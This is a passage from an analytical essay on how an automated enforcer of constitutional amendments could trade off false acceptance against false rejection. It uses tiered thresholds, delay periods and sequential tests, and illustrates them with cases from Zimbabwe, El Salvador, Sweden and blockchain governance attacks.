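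Designers could require the court's confirmation and at least one of the other two checks. If errors are independent, α is about 0.5 percent and β about 11 percent. Counting only random errors, this rule is worse than requiring any two of the three checks for a country with an 80 percent prior, because β is four times as high. But the usurper now needs 21 units instead of 6 to corrupt enough checks. Sah and Stiglitz note that a more complex arrangement can always do at least as well as a simple one in known conditions, but may do worse when conditions change. If the president later appoints the judges, the court might become the easiest of the three to corrupt.

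### Blocking an amendment by withholding a record

An incumbent can also use the public standard to stop a genuine amendment. Suppose the assembly and the voters have lawfully shortened the presidential term, and the president's interior ministry holds the district counts. If the enforcer requires all three checks, the ministry can block the amendment by not publishing the counts. It doesn't have to forge anything, and it can blame a computer fault. The chance of rejection is then 100 percent, rather than the β of 27 percent that described accidental failures.

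Under the two-of-three rule, the president would have to suppress two records to block an amendment, or all three if any one check were enough. Every extra record required makes an amendment harder to fake but also lets one more official block a real one. The old Kansas ruling on a secretary of state's failure to publish dealt with the same problem.

An enforcer could apply the Kansas principle by distinguishing a missing record from one that contradicts the amendment. With a 20 percent prior, it needs a likelihood ratio of 80 to accept an amendment. If the roll call and the court support the amendment but the published counts contradict it, the ratio is about 34, so the enforcer should reject it. If the counts are missing, the right decision depends on who holds them. Suppose a hostile ministry would withhold the counts for half of all genuine amendments, and fakes almost never have counts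 to publish. The missing counts then halve the ratio from the two passes, from 324 to 162, and the enforcer should still accept the amendment.

The ministry would side with the president on repealing the term limit, so it would have strong reason to publish real counts. Their absence should weigh heavily against the repeal.

A usurper who could fake two records might exploit any leniency towards missing records by accusing an opponent of hiding the third. The enforcer would need independent evidence that the record existed and that the opponent had it, such as receipts from the polling stations that sent in their counts. It would be simpler to give copies to several rival bodies beforehand, so that no single official could make a record disappear.

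An incumbent can also block a change by claiming that the vote was an attack. Some cryptocurrency projects are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which people who hold the project's tokens vote on how to spend its money or change its software. *Be Careful What You Vote For* (2023), a blog post about these votes, describes one such dispute. In 2022, token holders in the Aragon DAO voted to take control of a treasury worth about $174 million, which the Aragon Association held. In May 2023 the association announced that it would not hand the treasury over, because of what it called a coordinated attack on the DAO. Because the association held the money, it could act on this claim whether or not the claim was true. An enforcer that rejected amendments whenever an official alleged fraud would let any official block an amendment in the same way.

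### Keeping the standard secret

A secret standard keeps a usurper from knowing how many records to forge and an incumbent from knowing which one to withhold, but it also puts genuine amendments at risk. Suppose the enforcer is equally likely to require two checks or three, and nobody outside knows which. A usurper who can fake only two has an even chance of failing. An assembly that can document only two, perhaps because a fire destroyed the third record, has the same chance of failing, and it can't find out in advance which records it needs to keep.

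Keeping the standard secret would also tend to favour the wrong people. The sitting government probably bought the enforcer and employs the staff who maintain it, so a president is far more likely to learn the standard than an opposition party. If the enforcer kept answering them, outsiders could learn it by trial and error, at the risk of being caught. Lawful amenders could try this too, but each attempt might take them a two-year session.

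A secret weakness is also hard to repair once someone discovers it. *Be Careful What You Vote For* describes Compound, a lending system whose users must vote on software changes. When a flaw became public, the fix needed several days of voting and then another week before it took effect, so thieves had about ten days to exploit the flaw. If an enforcer's standard could change only by constitutional amendment, repairing it might take years, and the public debate would reveal the weakness to people who didn't already know about it.

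Designers could publish the standard but keep part of the inspection unpredictable. Suppose a usurper has falsified the counts in 40 of 400 districts. After all the districts have submitted their records, the enforcer picks 30 at random and compares their totals with the original ballots. The chance that it picks none of the falsified districts is about 4 percent. A lawful assembly loses little, since it knows beforehand that every district must keep its ballots. Nobody connected with the amendment could be allowed to influence the draw. The check also would not catch a usurper who had replaced the ballots as well as the counts.

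### A valid vote for a hidden change

All these checks test whether people voted for the amendment. In May 2023 an attacker took over Tornado Cash without falsifying any votes. Tornado Cash is a service that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and its token holders governed it, as in other DAOs. According to a report by the technology writer Molly White that *Be Careful What You Vote For* quotes, the attacker made a proposal supposedly about penalising participants who cheated. The token holders approved it, but its code contained an extra function, which the attacker used to obtain 1.2 million votes. There were only about 700,000 legitimate votes, so the attacker controlled every later decision.

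The attacker withdrew tokens that voters had locked in the system and sold some of them, and the token lost more than 30 percent of its value. The attacker later proposed to give control back, but held a majority of the votes and could decide whether that proposal passed.

A constitution would normally require that voters approved the change that actually took effect. By that standard this was a false acceptance, though one could argue otherwise because the system's rules required only a vote and there was one. A perfect count could not have prevented it. Suppose the repeal of the term limit also contained a clause letting the president certify future amendments, and the summary given to voters left that clause out. The roll call, the district counts and a court that looked only at procedure would all pass the amendment. All three checks have the same weakness to this kind of fake, so α is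 close to 100 percent under every rule in the table.

The Tornado Cash attack was more serious than the misleading ballot title in Arkansas, which concerned only printing contracts, because the attacker used a single hidden change to take over the voting system itself. Earlier, in 2022, an attacker had instead used a loan to get enough votes to pass a malicious proposal at Beanstalk, which issued a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth about a dollar.

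An enforcer could also check the content of an amendment. The easy part is to compare the text that voters saw with the text it is about to apply, and to reject the amendment if they differ. The text would also have to be impossible to alter after the vote. A security researcher quoted in the blog post warned that people who had inspected a proposal's published code could still be deceived, because a program that can delete itself can come back with different code.

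Working out what an unaltered text will do is harder. *Be Careful What You Vote For* compares this to California ballot propositions, where voters read a description but enact a change to the law. It adds that few people can predict how either law or code will work in every case. California has a neutral official write the summary, but the post argues that this probably wouldn't have made much difference at Tornado Cash, because professional code auditors often miss things.

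Besides summarizing the amendment, an AI system could test it on imagined cases to check who could change the constitution afterwards and whose consent they would need. In the example, this should expose the certification clause, which would let the president pass amendments alone. But a usurper could run the same model on draft after draft until it found no problems, then put that draft to the voters.

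## Thresholds that vary with the amendment

An enforcer that checks what an amendment would do can also use the result to decide how much proof of authenticity to require. A fake change to the rate of road tax is easy to reverse, but a fake clause that lets the president amend the constitution alone may be permanent. The harm of false acceptance relative to false rejection differs between the two, so they should have different acceptance thresholds.

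The table continues the example with a separation of 3 and a prior of 80 percent. The last two columns give the expected harm per 100 claimed amendments of each kind, counting a false rejection of that kind as 1.

| Amendment | Cost ratio | Acceptance threshold | α | β | Harm with its own threshold | Harm if all face 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor change | 5 | 83% | 5.8% | 7.7% | 12 | 15 |
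| Term limit | 20 | 95% | 2.1% | 17% | 22 | 22 |
| Amendment rule | 200 | 99.5% | 0.25% | 42% | 44 | 97 |

A single 95 percent threshold raises the harm from errors by about 30 percent for minor changes and more than doubles it for changes to the amendment rule. With a single 99.5 percent threshold, the enforcer would reject 42 percent of genuine road-tax amendments, and the harm from errors on minor changes would nearly triple.

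The ratio of 200 suits a clause that hands the president the amending power, but it is too high for some other changes to the same article. For example, wrongly rejecting an amendment that replaces a burnt seal would leave the country unable to amend its constitution. If that makes a false rejection ten times as harmful, the ratio drops to 20 and β to 17 percent. Setting thresholds by article number would therefore apply the strictest test to some of the most urgent repairs.

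### How much support, and how sure

Drafters can protect a provision by requiring more votes to change it or more certainty that the change received the required votes, but either requirement can prevent a majority from amending it.

If the drafters raise the required support to 75 percent, any bloc with just over a quarter of the seats can veto change for as long as it keeps them. A majority of 74 percent then can't lawfully pass its amendment, and its defeat doesn't count towards β.

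Raising the required certainty can block even an amendment that the whole country supports, because the available evidence has a maximum strength. In the earlier example, when one office could corrupt all three checks, passing all three gave a likelihood ratio of only about 72. With an 80 percent prior, a change to the amendment rule needs a ratio of 50, so that evidence is just enough. With a 50 percent prior, it needs 200, so no such change can ever pass. Minor amendments need a ratio of only 5 and would still pass, so the country might not notice the problem until it tried to repair its amendment rule.

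The two settings interact when a vote is close. Suppose a referendum needs two thirds, and counting mistakes give the result a standard error of one percentage point. If the reported yes vote is 68 percent, and the enforcer had no view of the result beforehand, it can be about 91 percent sure that the true figure reached two thirds. That is enough for a minor change but not for a term limit. The enforcer needs a reported vote of about 68.3 percent to be 95 percent sure, and about 69.2 percent to be 99.5 percent sure. Requiring 99.5 percent certainty effectively adds about two and a half points to the required majority. If the drafters also raise that majority to 75 percent, an amendment needs a reported vote of about 77.6 percent to meet the same standard of certainty.

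This extra hurdle burdens honest narrow majorities but doesn't stop a usurper, who can invent a result of 80 percent and clear it easily. Recounting a close vote would be better than rejecting it. If the standard error is reduced to a tenth of a percentage point, the added hurdle shrinks to about a quarter of a point, even at 99.5 percent certainty. The enforcer can then focus on whether the record is authentic.

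### Tiers in written constitutions

Many constitutions already require more support for some amendments than for others. Dixon and Landau (2018), in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, argue that a single moderate rule gets neither the benefits of flexibility nor those of rigidity. Technical provisions, such as how levels of government share revenue, may need frequent correction, while the rules that keep elections competitive need protection from whoever is in power. Dixon and Landau would make most provisions fairly easy to change and reserve a harder procedure for the "democratic minimum core", which includes free elections, independent courts and limits on the executive. They prefer few tiers, perhaps two, not counting replacement of the whole constitution, because putting too many provisions on the higher tier makes the constitution rigid.

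South Africa is one of their examples. The table sets out section 74 of its constitution, as it appears in acts.co.za's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) and ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 4*.

| What the amendment changes | National Assembly | National Council of Provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 (the founding values) or the 75 percent rule itself | 75 percent | Six provinces |
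| Chapter 2 (the Bill of Rights) | Two thirds | Six provinces |
| Anything else | Two thirds | Six provinces, but only if the change affects the council or the provinces |

The 75 percent rule also applies to amendments of the rule itself. Otherwise a two-thirds majority could repeal it and then rewrite the founding values. The rest of section 74 falls under the default rule in the last row.

How much a supermajority requirement protects a constitution depends on the party system. Dixon and Landau, writing partly with South Africa in mind, point out that a dominant party can often reach two thirds or more without negotiating with anybody. The African National Congress lost its majority there in 2024, which made two thirds much harder to reach although nobody had changed the rule. In Hungary in 2010, the Fidesz party won over two thirds of the seats with a simple majority of votes, then amended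 the constitution and later replaced it. An automated enforcer with a stricter acceptance threshold would not have helped, since the votes in parliament were real.

### Disputes over the tier

The main objection to tiers is that somebody has to decide which tier applies. Ecuador's constitution lets Congress pass ordinary amendments on its own, requires a referendum for changes to the "fundamental structure", and requires a constituent assembly for anything that restricts rights. When President Rafael Correa proposed to abolish presidential term limits, the Constitutional Court allowed him to use the easiest route, through a Congress he controlled. Dixon and Landau report that the court reasoned partly that the change expanded rights, because voters could choose from more candidates and politicians could stand again.

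On the same reasoning, restoring the limits would restrict rights and might need a constituent assembly, so a single classification had made the safeguard easy to remove and potentially very hard to restore. Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, faced a real threat that the court would require such an assembly, and he used a questionable manoeuvre to schedule a referendum before it could decide. Voters restored the limits in 2018.

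Tiers did have some effect in Ecuador. The opposition argued publicly that such a basic change needed a referendum, and large protests forced Correa's side to postpone the change until after the 2017 election, so he had to leave office first. An enforcer that accepted the court's classification would have had no grounds to delay the change.

Zimbabwe's government avoided the higher tier by drafting an amendment that did not trigger it. Section 328(7) of the constitution provides that an amendment lengthening a term of office does not apply to anyone who already held that office, and changing section 328 requires a referendum. In July 2026 President Emmerson Mnangagwa signed an amendment that lengthens presidential terms from five years to seven and has parliament, instead of voters, choose the president. According to Human Rights Watch's *Zimbabwe Constitution Amended to Extend President's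 Term* (2026), the amendment keeps him in office two extra years, until 2030.

The amendment leaves section 328(7) in place but applies the longer term to the incumbent "notwithstanding" that section. Nyathi (2026), in *Constitutional Circumvention and the Limits of Amendment Power*, calls this an attempt to amend the section without amending it, and argues that the lawful route would have been to change section 328(7) first, with a referendum. NewsDay's *Executive consolidation by constitutional disruption* reports the justice minister's answer that the bill adjusts "election cycles" and does not alter term limits.

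Counting votes more carefully would not settle this, because the bill won 216 votes when it first came before the National Assembly, 29 more than it needed, according to The Zimbabwean's *ConCourt reserves judgment in Kawa and Machingura challenge to CAB3* (2026). The Herald's *CAB3 lawsuits crumble* reports that, before the bill passed, the Constitutional Court declined to consider the substance of the objection. On 18 November 2026, after the amendment had become law, the court heard two more challenges and reserved judgment. One concerns section 328(7). In the other, the challengers argue that parliament inserted about ten provisions without first publishing them for consultation (allAfrica, *Zimbabwe*, 2026). An enforcer in Zimbabwe would have had to choose a tier in July, before any ruling on either point.

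If the enforcer classifies amendments by the section numbers they mention, drafters can avoid mentioning the protected ones. Dixon and Landau expect this problem with any list of protected sections. A government that cannot amend the free speech clause can change who regulates the media, or weaken the courts and then sue its critics. They also cite Kim Scheppele's account of Hungary, where each change resembled a rule in some other democracy but the combination made the ruling party very hard to remove. They therefore recommend protecting broad principles, such as the constitution's basic structure, and adding specific rules for known dangers such as changes to term limits.

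Current AI models are less suited than judges to applying broad principles, because their answers to constitutional questions can change with the wording. Dixon and Landau note that opponents can also rally more easily around a specific rule, such as a clear ban on a second term, than around an abstract principle. An enforcer could apply both kinds of test and use the stricter result, provided its designers allowed for mistakes in classification.

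Those mistakes can undo much of the benefit of having tiers. In the example, treating a fake change to the amendment rule as a minor amendment raises its chance of acceptance from 0.25 to 5.8 percent, a factor of 23. If the enforcer makes this mistake with only one such fake in ten, α for the top tier still triples, to about 0.8 percent. Sending every doubtful case to the top tier protects better against usurpers but leads the enforcer to reject more genuine amendments. If one minor amendment in five looks doubtful, β for minor amendments rises from 7.7 to about 15 percent.

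The enforcer has to judge a package of changes by its most dangerous clause, or a usurper could hide a new amendment rule in a tax reform. But opponents of a popular reform could then attach a dangerous-looking clause to it to push the whole package into the top tier. South Africa's ban on including unrelated ordinary legislation in constitutional amendment bills doesn't prevent this. Limiting each amendment to a single subject would help more, and Dixon and Landau think it might also defeat some undemocratic changes, though nobody has tested the idea.

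### Tezos and Cardano

Software can already enforce tiers of rules. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) proposes a constitution for AI agents that run buildings, with a separate system that blocks any command that breaks the rules. Ghoroghi observes that existing frameworks can represent rules at different levels but offer no theory of which rules belong at each level. Two blockchains already divide their rules into tiers without such a theory.

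Tezos lets holders of its currency vote on changes to its software, mostly through delegates. Tezos' *The Amendment (and Voting) Process* describes five periods of about 14 days each: proposals, a first vote, a pause for scrutiny, a second vote, and time to prepare for the change. A change passes each vote only if turnout reaches a quorum and more than 80 percent of the votes for or against it are in favor. Votes count in proportion to the currency behind them.

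The quorum follows past turnout. After each vote, the software updates a running average, giving the latest turnout a weight of 20 percent and the old average a weight of 80 percent. The quorum is then

quorum = 0.2 + 0.5 × average turnout

so it always lies between 20 and 70 percent. Tezos began with a fixed starting quorum of 80 percent. An amendment called Babylon introduced the running average, with limits of 30 and 70 percent, according to Nomadic Labs (2021), a company that develops Tezos software. The lower limit has since dropped to 20 percent.

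The formula is meant to keep amendment possible when some delegates stop voting, but it fails if turnout stays too low. If turnout settles at 30 percent, the quorum falls towards 35 percent and never reaches 30, so every vote fails. A steady turnout has to be at least 40 percent to meet the quorum it produces, and under Babylon's limits it had to be at least 50 percent. An adjustable threshold can therefore still cause lockout, even though it falls each time turnout misses it.

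A quorum also gives opponents a reason not to vote. Suppose average turnout is 60 percent, so the quorum is 50 percent. Supporters of a change hold 42 percent of the currency and opponents hold 10 percent. If everyone in both groups votes, turnout is 52 percent, about 81 percent of the votes are in favour, and the change passes. If the opponents don't vote, turnout is 42 percent and the change fails. After about ten such failures, which would take most of a year, the quorum would drop low enough for the supporters to pass the change alone.

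Tezos has amended itself repeatedly. CoinDesk's *In First, Tezos Blockchain Activates Upgrade By Token Holder Voting* (2019) reported the first upgrade by vote in May 2019, and Tezos' *Ushuaia* describes the network's 21st upgrade proposal, which delegates were considering in spring 2026. The system has an unusual weakness, because delegates vote on a short code that identifies the new software, and the network installs whatever the code refers to. If they approve software that cannot run, the whole chain gets stuck. A valid vote could therefore stop all later amendments, which is what the enforcer's designers fear from a false rejection.

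Tezos applies the same rule to every amendment. Zellic's *Component*, a security assessment of another blockchain's voting software, describes a version of the rule that keeps separate running averages of turnout for constitutional amendments, laws and general proposals. Low turnout on routine business therefore can't reduce the quorum for changing the constitution.

Cardano, another blockchain, comes closer to a tiered design. It has seven types of governance action with different voting rules. Elected representatives, the operators who run the network, and a constitutional committee all take part. The full system has been running since 29 January 2025, according to Cardano's documentation. In mid-2026 it controlled a treasury worth about $235 million.

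A script automatically checks two of the seven types of action: changes to technical settings and treasury withdrawals. It blocks proposals that break the written limits it can test, and the committee judges the rest. Intersect's 2024 *Constitutional Convention draft version day 2* provided that if the written limits and the script differed, the script would prevail until a vote changed it. Under that clause, a programming mistake would in effect have become part of the constitution. But the script doesn't check the type of action that replaces the script, so a faulty script can't block its own replacement. An enforcer's designers could copy this arrangement, but they would need to protect the repair route strongly, because a usurper would target it first.

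The best-documented recent proposal to fail on Cardano was the Cardano Foundation's request for 7.8 million ada, the network's currency, to hold a summit in Singapore. The Defiant's *Cardano Community Votes Down 7.8M ADA Summit Budget* reports that 65.21 percent voted yes, 1.46 points short of the required two thirds. The foundation cancelled the event after the vote, which LeoDex's *Cardano Foundation cancels 2026 summit after governance vote falls short* dates to 29 May 2026. The software applied the rule correctly, so this was not a false rejection.

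Blockchains record votes so precisely that a margin of 1.46 points leaves no doubt about who won. A country's enforcer might have to rely on a less precise count. If the summit had instead won by 1.46 points in a count with a standard error of one point, an enforcer would have been only about 93 percent sure of the result and would have rejected it at a 95 percent threshold. Tezos and Cardano therefore offer experience in setting how much support a change needs, but almost none in setting how sure an enforcer must be that the change had that support.

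### Who may move the threshold

A strict threshold protects very little if a usurper can lower it first. South Africa guards against this by requiring a 75 percent vote to change its 75 percent rule. Tezos, by contrast, lets an ordinary amendment change the amendment process. For an automated enforcer, any change to the schedule of cost ratios or to the instructions for sorting amendments into tiers would have to meet the top tier's threshold.

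Raising a threshold can be dangerous too. A party that briefly held 76 percent of the seats could raise the threshold for changing its own policies to 90 percent, then block changes to them even after losing the next election. One safeguard is to require any increase to win the level of support it would impose, so a party would need 90 percent support to raise the threshold that high.

A threshold doesn't bind people who can act without the vote. On the NEAR blockchain, a proposal to halve the rate at which the network issues new currency won a majority but missed its threshold of 66.67 percent. Blockworks' *NEAR's inflation reduction vote fails pass threshold* reported that the change might go ahead anyway. The engineers who maintain an automated enforcer could also be able to put a rejected amendment into effect.

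The simplest policy is a fixed schedule that assigns each kind of amendment its threshold in advance. Everyone can plan around it, including a usurper, who will draft amendments to fit the tier that is easiest to pass. A usurper may also succeed by splitting one large change into several minor ones. The chance that three fake minor amendments all pass is only about 0.02 percent if each has to succeed independently, but 5.8 percent if the same forged records get all three through.

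A schedule can also change with time, and the people who benefit from a period of easy amendment may extend it. The constitution of the Irish Free State let parliament amend it by ordinary law for the first eight years and required a referendum after that. In 1929 parliament used that power to extend the period to sixteen years, so the referendum requirement never took effect.

Another policy automatically lowers the threshold after repeated rejections, on the theory that a majority that keeps resubmitting an amendment is probably real. Suppose the enforcer halves the required likelihood ratio after each rejection. For a change to the amendment rule, the ratio starts at 50 and is about 1.6 after five rejections. The chance that a genuine amendment with a lasting flaw in its records is still rejected on the sixth attempt drops from 42 to about 9 percent.

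A usurper can accumulate rejections as easily as a real majority can. By the sixth attempt, α is about 5 percent, 20 times its starting value. A usurper who tries a different forgery each time has about an 11 percent chance of at least one success in six attempts, compared with 1.5 percent if the threshold had stayed fixed. A safer response to a rejection would be to let the assembly submit other kinds of evidence, such as sworn statements from members or a fresh count. This would help a real majority whose paperwork was defective without lowering the standard for everyone.

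The opposite policy tightens the threshold in an emergency, when coups are more likely and checks are less reliable. If the enforcer raises the cost ratio for a term-limit amendment from 20 to 200, the false acceptance rate α falls from 2.1 to 0.25 percent, but the false rejection rate β rises from 17 to 42 percent. A president who expected to lose power through a genuine amendment could declare an emergency to make the enforcer more likely to reject it. Presidents can do this without proper grounds, as happened when South Korea's president declared martial law.

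The trigger should therefore be something the incumbent can't simply announce. Dixon and Landau cite a French rule that forbids amendments when the president has resigned, died or been impeached. These public events are hard to stage, but a complete ban makes β 100 percent while it lasts. Alternatively, the enforcer could tighten the standard only for amendments that give the incumbent more power or more time. It would then have to recognise these amendments even when they are presented as something else. For example, Zimbabwe's justice minister described two more years in office as a change to the election cycle.

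## Delay periods

A delay period is a wait between the claim that an amendment passed and its taking effect. It gives new evidence time to appear, whereas a threshold applies only to evidence the enforcer already has. During the delay, a district official may notice that the published count differs from the tally sheet, and opponents may reach a court. A usurper may also lose control of the assembly, since it is harder to keep soldiers in a chamber for six months than for an afternoon.

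Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each week that somebody exposes a fake amendment, and the enforcer applies any amendment that nobody has exposed by the end of the wait. The wait helps only if the people who know about the fraud can learn of the claimed amendment, speak without fear of arrest, and get their evidence to the enforcer. If each condition holds for 80 percent of fakes, independently of the others, all three hold for only about half.

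| Length of wait | Fakes still unexposed if objectors can always get through | Fakes still unexposed if they can get through in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 41% | 70% |
| 12 weeks | 7% | 53% |
| 26 weeks | 0.3% | 50% |

If genuine amendments never attract a convincing but false exposure, 12 weeks without an exposure has a likelihood ratio of about 15 in a country where objectors can always get through. Where they can get through only half the time, the ratio stays below 2 however long the wait. Designers of an enforcer for the second country would do better to publish every claim immediately and give objectors a channel that the government does not run than to lengthen the wait.

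### Wald's sequential test

A fixed wait wastes time when the evidence is clear early on. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The enforcer calculates the likelihood ratio of each new observation and takes its natural logarithm. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, it can keep a running total, which starts at zero. It accepts the amendment if the total reaches an upper boundary, rejects it if the total falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for the next observation. The boundaries depend on the error rates that the designers will tolerate:

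upper = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower = ln(β / (1 − α))

With an α of 0.1 percent and a β of 5 percent, the boundaries are about 6.9 and −3.0. The enforcer therefore accepts the amendment when the evidence is 950 times as probable if the amendment is genuine as if it is fake, and rejects it when the evidence is about 20 times as probable if the amendment is fake as if it is genuine.

Suppose the enforcer receives one observation a day, such as a recount from another district, and each has a separation of 1. Scores then average 0 for fake amendments and 1 for genuine ones, and a score of x adds x − 0.5 to the total. Scores of 1.8, 0.2 and 1.6 would take the total to 1.3, then 1.0, then 2.1, and the enforcer would keep waiting.

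A genuine amendment gains half a point a day on average. It finishes at 6.9 in 95 percent of cases and at −3.0 in the rest, for an average of about 6.4, so it takes about 13 days. A fake loses half a point a day on average and nearly always finishes at −3.0, so it takes about 6 days. A test with a fixed number of observations would need about 22 for the same error rates. Its cutoff must be 3.09 standard deviations above the centre for fakes and 1.64 below the centre for genuine amendments, so the centres must be 4.7 standard deviations apart. That distance grows with the square root of the number of observations, and 4.7² is about 22.

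The averages are slightly too low, because the total usually overshoots a boundary instead of landing exactly on it. Individual cases also vary a lot, and roughly one genuine amendment in ten would still need more than 22 days.

A bigger problem is that Wald's formulas assume the errors in different observations are independent, which is rarely true of political evidence. Twenty newspapers may print the same ministry press release, and the officials recounting different districts may answer to the same party boss. If the errors in any two observations have a correlation of 0.3, α rises from 0.1 percent to about 15 percent, and β from 5 percent to more than 20 percent. The shared error pushes the total in the same direction every day, so waiting doesn't cancel it out.

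A usurper can also choose the order in which evidence appears. If friendly districts report first, the total may cross the upper boundary before the others report. To guard against this, an enforcer could treat everything from one source as a single observation and wait a minimum time before accepting any amendment. It could still reject an obvious fake at once.

### An election between two votes

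Delay periods in constitutions long predate the idea of automated enforcement. Albert (2019) notes in *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment* that many democratic constitutions regulate the timing of amendments, although scholars have paid little attention to this.

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, has to pass an amendment twice in identical words, with a general election in between. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* explains that this gives time to reflect and think through the consequences. Under *The Instrument of Government* (2024), scandinavianlaw.se's translation of Sweden's main constitutional law, the proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before the election, though five sixths of the constitutional committee can waive this. Within 15 days of the first vote, a tenth of the members can ask for a referendum, and a third can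 force one. The referendum takes place on election day and can defeat the proposal but not enact it.

In Sweden, the wait between votes ends with an event, so its length varies. The Riksdag first voted to put abortion rights in the constitution on 20 May 2026 and gave its final approval less than six months later, on 11 November, according to its *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026). Karpmyr's *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar* (2026) reports that an amendment on dismissing the parliamentary ombudsmen waited from June 2023 until November 2026.

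An election between the two votes helps an enforcer because a newly elected assembly casts the second vote. A usurper who controls the chamber for a day would also have to win or falsify an election. If the enforcer recorded each first vote when it happened, nobody could backdate one. In the term-limit example, it could reject the president's last-minute certificate because it had no record of a first vote before the last election.

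On 4 November 2026 the Riksdag used this procedure to adopt stricter rules for constitutional amendments. From April 2027, the first vote will need at least half of all members and the second will need two thirds (Riksdag, *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)*, 2026). Until then, a simple majority of those voting is enough in both votes. The first vote will also normally have to take place at least four months before election day (Riksdag, *Vilande grundlagsändringar 2026*). The election was on 13 September, so the first vote on abortion would have missed that deadline by a week.

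The Sweden Democrats, the second-largest party after the 2022 election, opposed the change and used the delay to fight it. In October 2025, 38 of their members asked for a referendum. The request got 70 votes, short of the 117 it needed, with 257 against, according to the Riksdag. The party could still campaign against the change at the election, after which the new Riksdag approved it by 284 to 61 (Teige 2026, *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards*). Because the objectors knew about the proposal, could speak safely and could reach the people deciding, their defeat makes it much easier to believe that the majority was real.

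The procedure has drawbacks. Ruotsi (2025), in *Political Consensus in the Balance*, points out that because the two decisions must be identical, the second Riksdag has to accept or reject the whole package. If members find a drafting mistake during the wait, they can't fix it without starting again. The Sweden Democrats argued that requiring a two-thirds majority for all provisions could block urgent reforms, and several bodies the government consulted wanted the stricter rule only for the most important provisions. The government replied that it was extremely difficult to say which provisions those were.

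### El Salvador

El Salvador used to have a similar rule. Under article 248 of its 1983 constitution, one assembly approved an amendment by a simple majority and the next had to ratify it by two thirds. The article also barred amendments to the rules on presidents leaving office. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, counts six provisions that banned consecutive re-election, one of which made insurrection a duty if a president violated the ban.

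In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, began by replacing the constitutional court. On 1 May 2021, its new assembly majority removed every judge of the Constitutional Chamber and appointed replacements the same day, without following the constitution's selection procedure. Four months later, the new judges ruled that Bukele could stand again. He won a second term in February 2024, and his party won 54 of the 60 seats in the next assembly.

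The outgoing assembly then changed article 248 in its last session, on 29 April 2024. It passed the change with 66 votes, according to El Salvador Now's *Legislative Assembly changes how constitution can be amended* (2024). The old route remained, but the change also let the same assembly both approve and ratify an amendment if three quarters of its members agreed. Nuevas Ideas was about to have 90 percent of the seats, enough to meet that threshold alone.

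The new assembly ratified the change on 29 January 2025 with 57 of 60 votes and no public comment (Gressier, 2025, *With a Stroke of the Pen, Bukele Rewrites Constitution*). After that, amendments no longer required an election or a second assembly.

On 31 July 2025 El Salvador's assembly abolished presidential term limits by 57 votes to 3. It also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, ended run-off elections and brought the next presidential election forward to 2027. The assembly approved the changes at 8 p.m. and ratified them two hours later, according to Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador's Democracy Is Dying* (2025). The vote took place the day before the August holidays, according to Hivos' *Constitutional reform to eliminate presidential term limits approved with no public scrutiny*.

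An enforcer that only counted votes would have accepted both amendments, because Nuevas Ideas had the votes. The change to article 248 would even have satisfied a rule requiring a nine-month wait and approval by two different assemblies. But the first vote came after the election that chose the second assembly, so voters had no chance to respond to the proposal. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas Reforms Constitution, Despite Timeline Prohibitions* (2024) explains that the Constitutional Chamber had earlier ruled that the election must come between the two votes. According to Gressier, a 2017 ruling also required the first approval at least six months before the assembly's term ended. An enforcer that checked the order of events would have had good reason to reject the change.

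An enforcer would also have had grounds to reject the July amendments. Olmedo argues that they were invalid because the new article 248 still banned changes to the re-election rules. The amendments also had to be published before ratification, and the party's leader in the assembly held up certificates stating that the official gazette had already published them. El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) reports that the latest edition on the gazette's website was a week old, and that the site still lacked the amendments at noon the next day. Even a one-day wait would have given an enforcer time to compare the certificates with the public record.

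But a longer wait might not have changed the result. Olmedo cites a survey in which 67.3 percent of Salvadorans had some or a lot of confidence in Bukele, so his party could well have won another election. But 57.9 percent thought they might suffer for criticising him or the government. After the April 2024 vote, police stopped and searched buses bringing protesters to the capital, and Human Rights Watch says more than 100 journalists, lawyers and activists have fled the country. In those conditions, a lack of objections would be weak evidence of public support.

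A country could still make the delay harder to remove by applying any change that shortens the wait only to amendments that an assembly first passes after the next election. In El Salvador, this would have kept the shortcut out of use until after the 2027 legislative election. Bukele's party might have won that election too, but voters would at least have known what the next assembly could do.

### Beanstalk, Compound and Lido

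Blockchain projects have tried much shorter waits. At Beanstalk, an emergency proposal could pass with two thirds of the votes once it had been public for a day. An attacker submitted one on 16 April 2022. The next day, in a single transaction that took seconds, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to get more than two thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, emptied the project's funds and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept nearly $80 million.

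The one-day wait came before the vote, when the attacker did not yet control anything. A wait after the vote would have stopped this attack, because loans of this type have to be repaid within the same transaction. The attacker would have needed to hold $1 billion for days, while everyone else could see what had happened. Similarly, a usurper who controls an assembly for one afternoon would have to stay in control throughout a wait after the vote, if the assembly can cancel the amendment during that time. For a delay to work, people also have to notice the danger, which the voters at Tornado Cash did not.

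Compound had a compulsory wait in the right place, but it made a faulty software update more harmful by delaying the repair. In September 2021 the update began paying some users far too much of Compound's own token, putting about $80 million at risk. Nobody had the power to stop the payments, and before the repair could take effect, someone used an ordinary public function to move about $68 million more into the faulty program.

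An emergency route that lets urgent repairs skip the delay can also be used by an attacker, as happened at Beanstalk. A safer arrangement is an emergency power that can only pause part of a system and expires after a few days. It could have limited Compound's losses without allowing anyone to rewrite the rules. A constitution would need to be more careful about what it lets officials pause, since a president who could pause an election could stay in office without an amendment.

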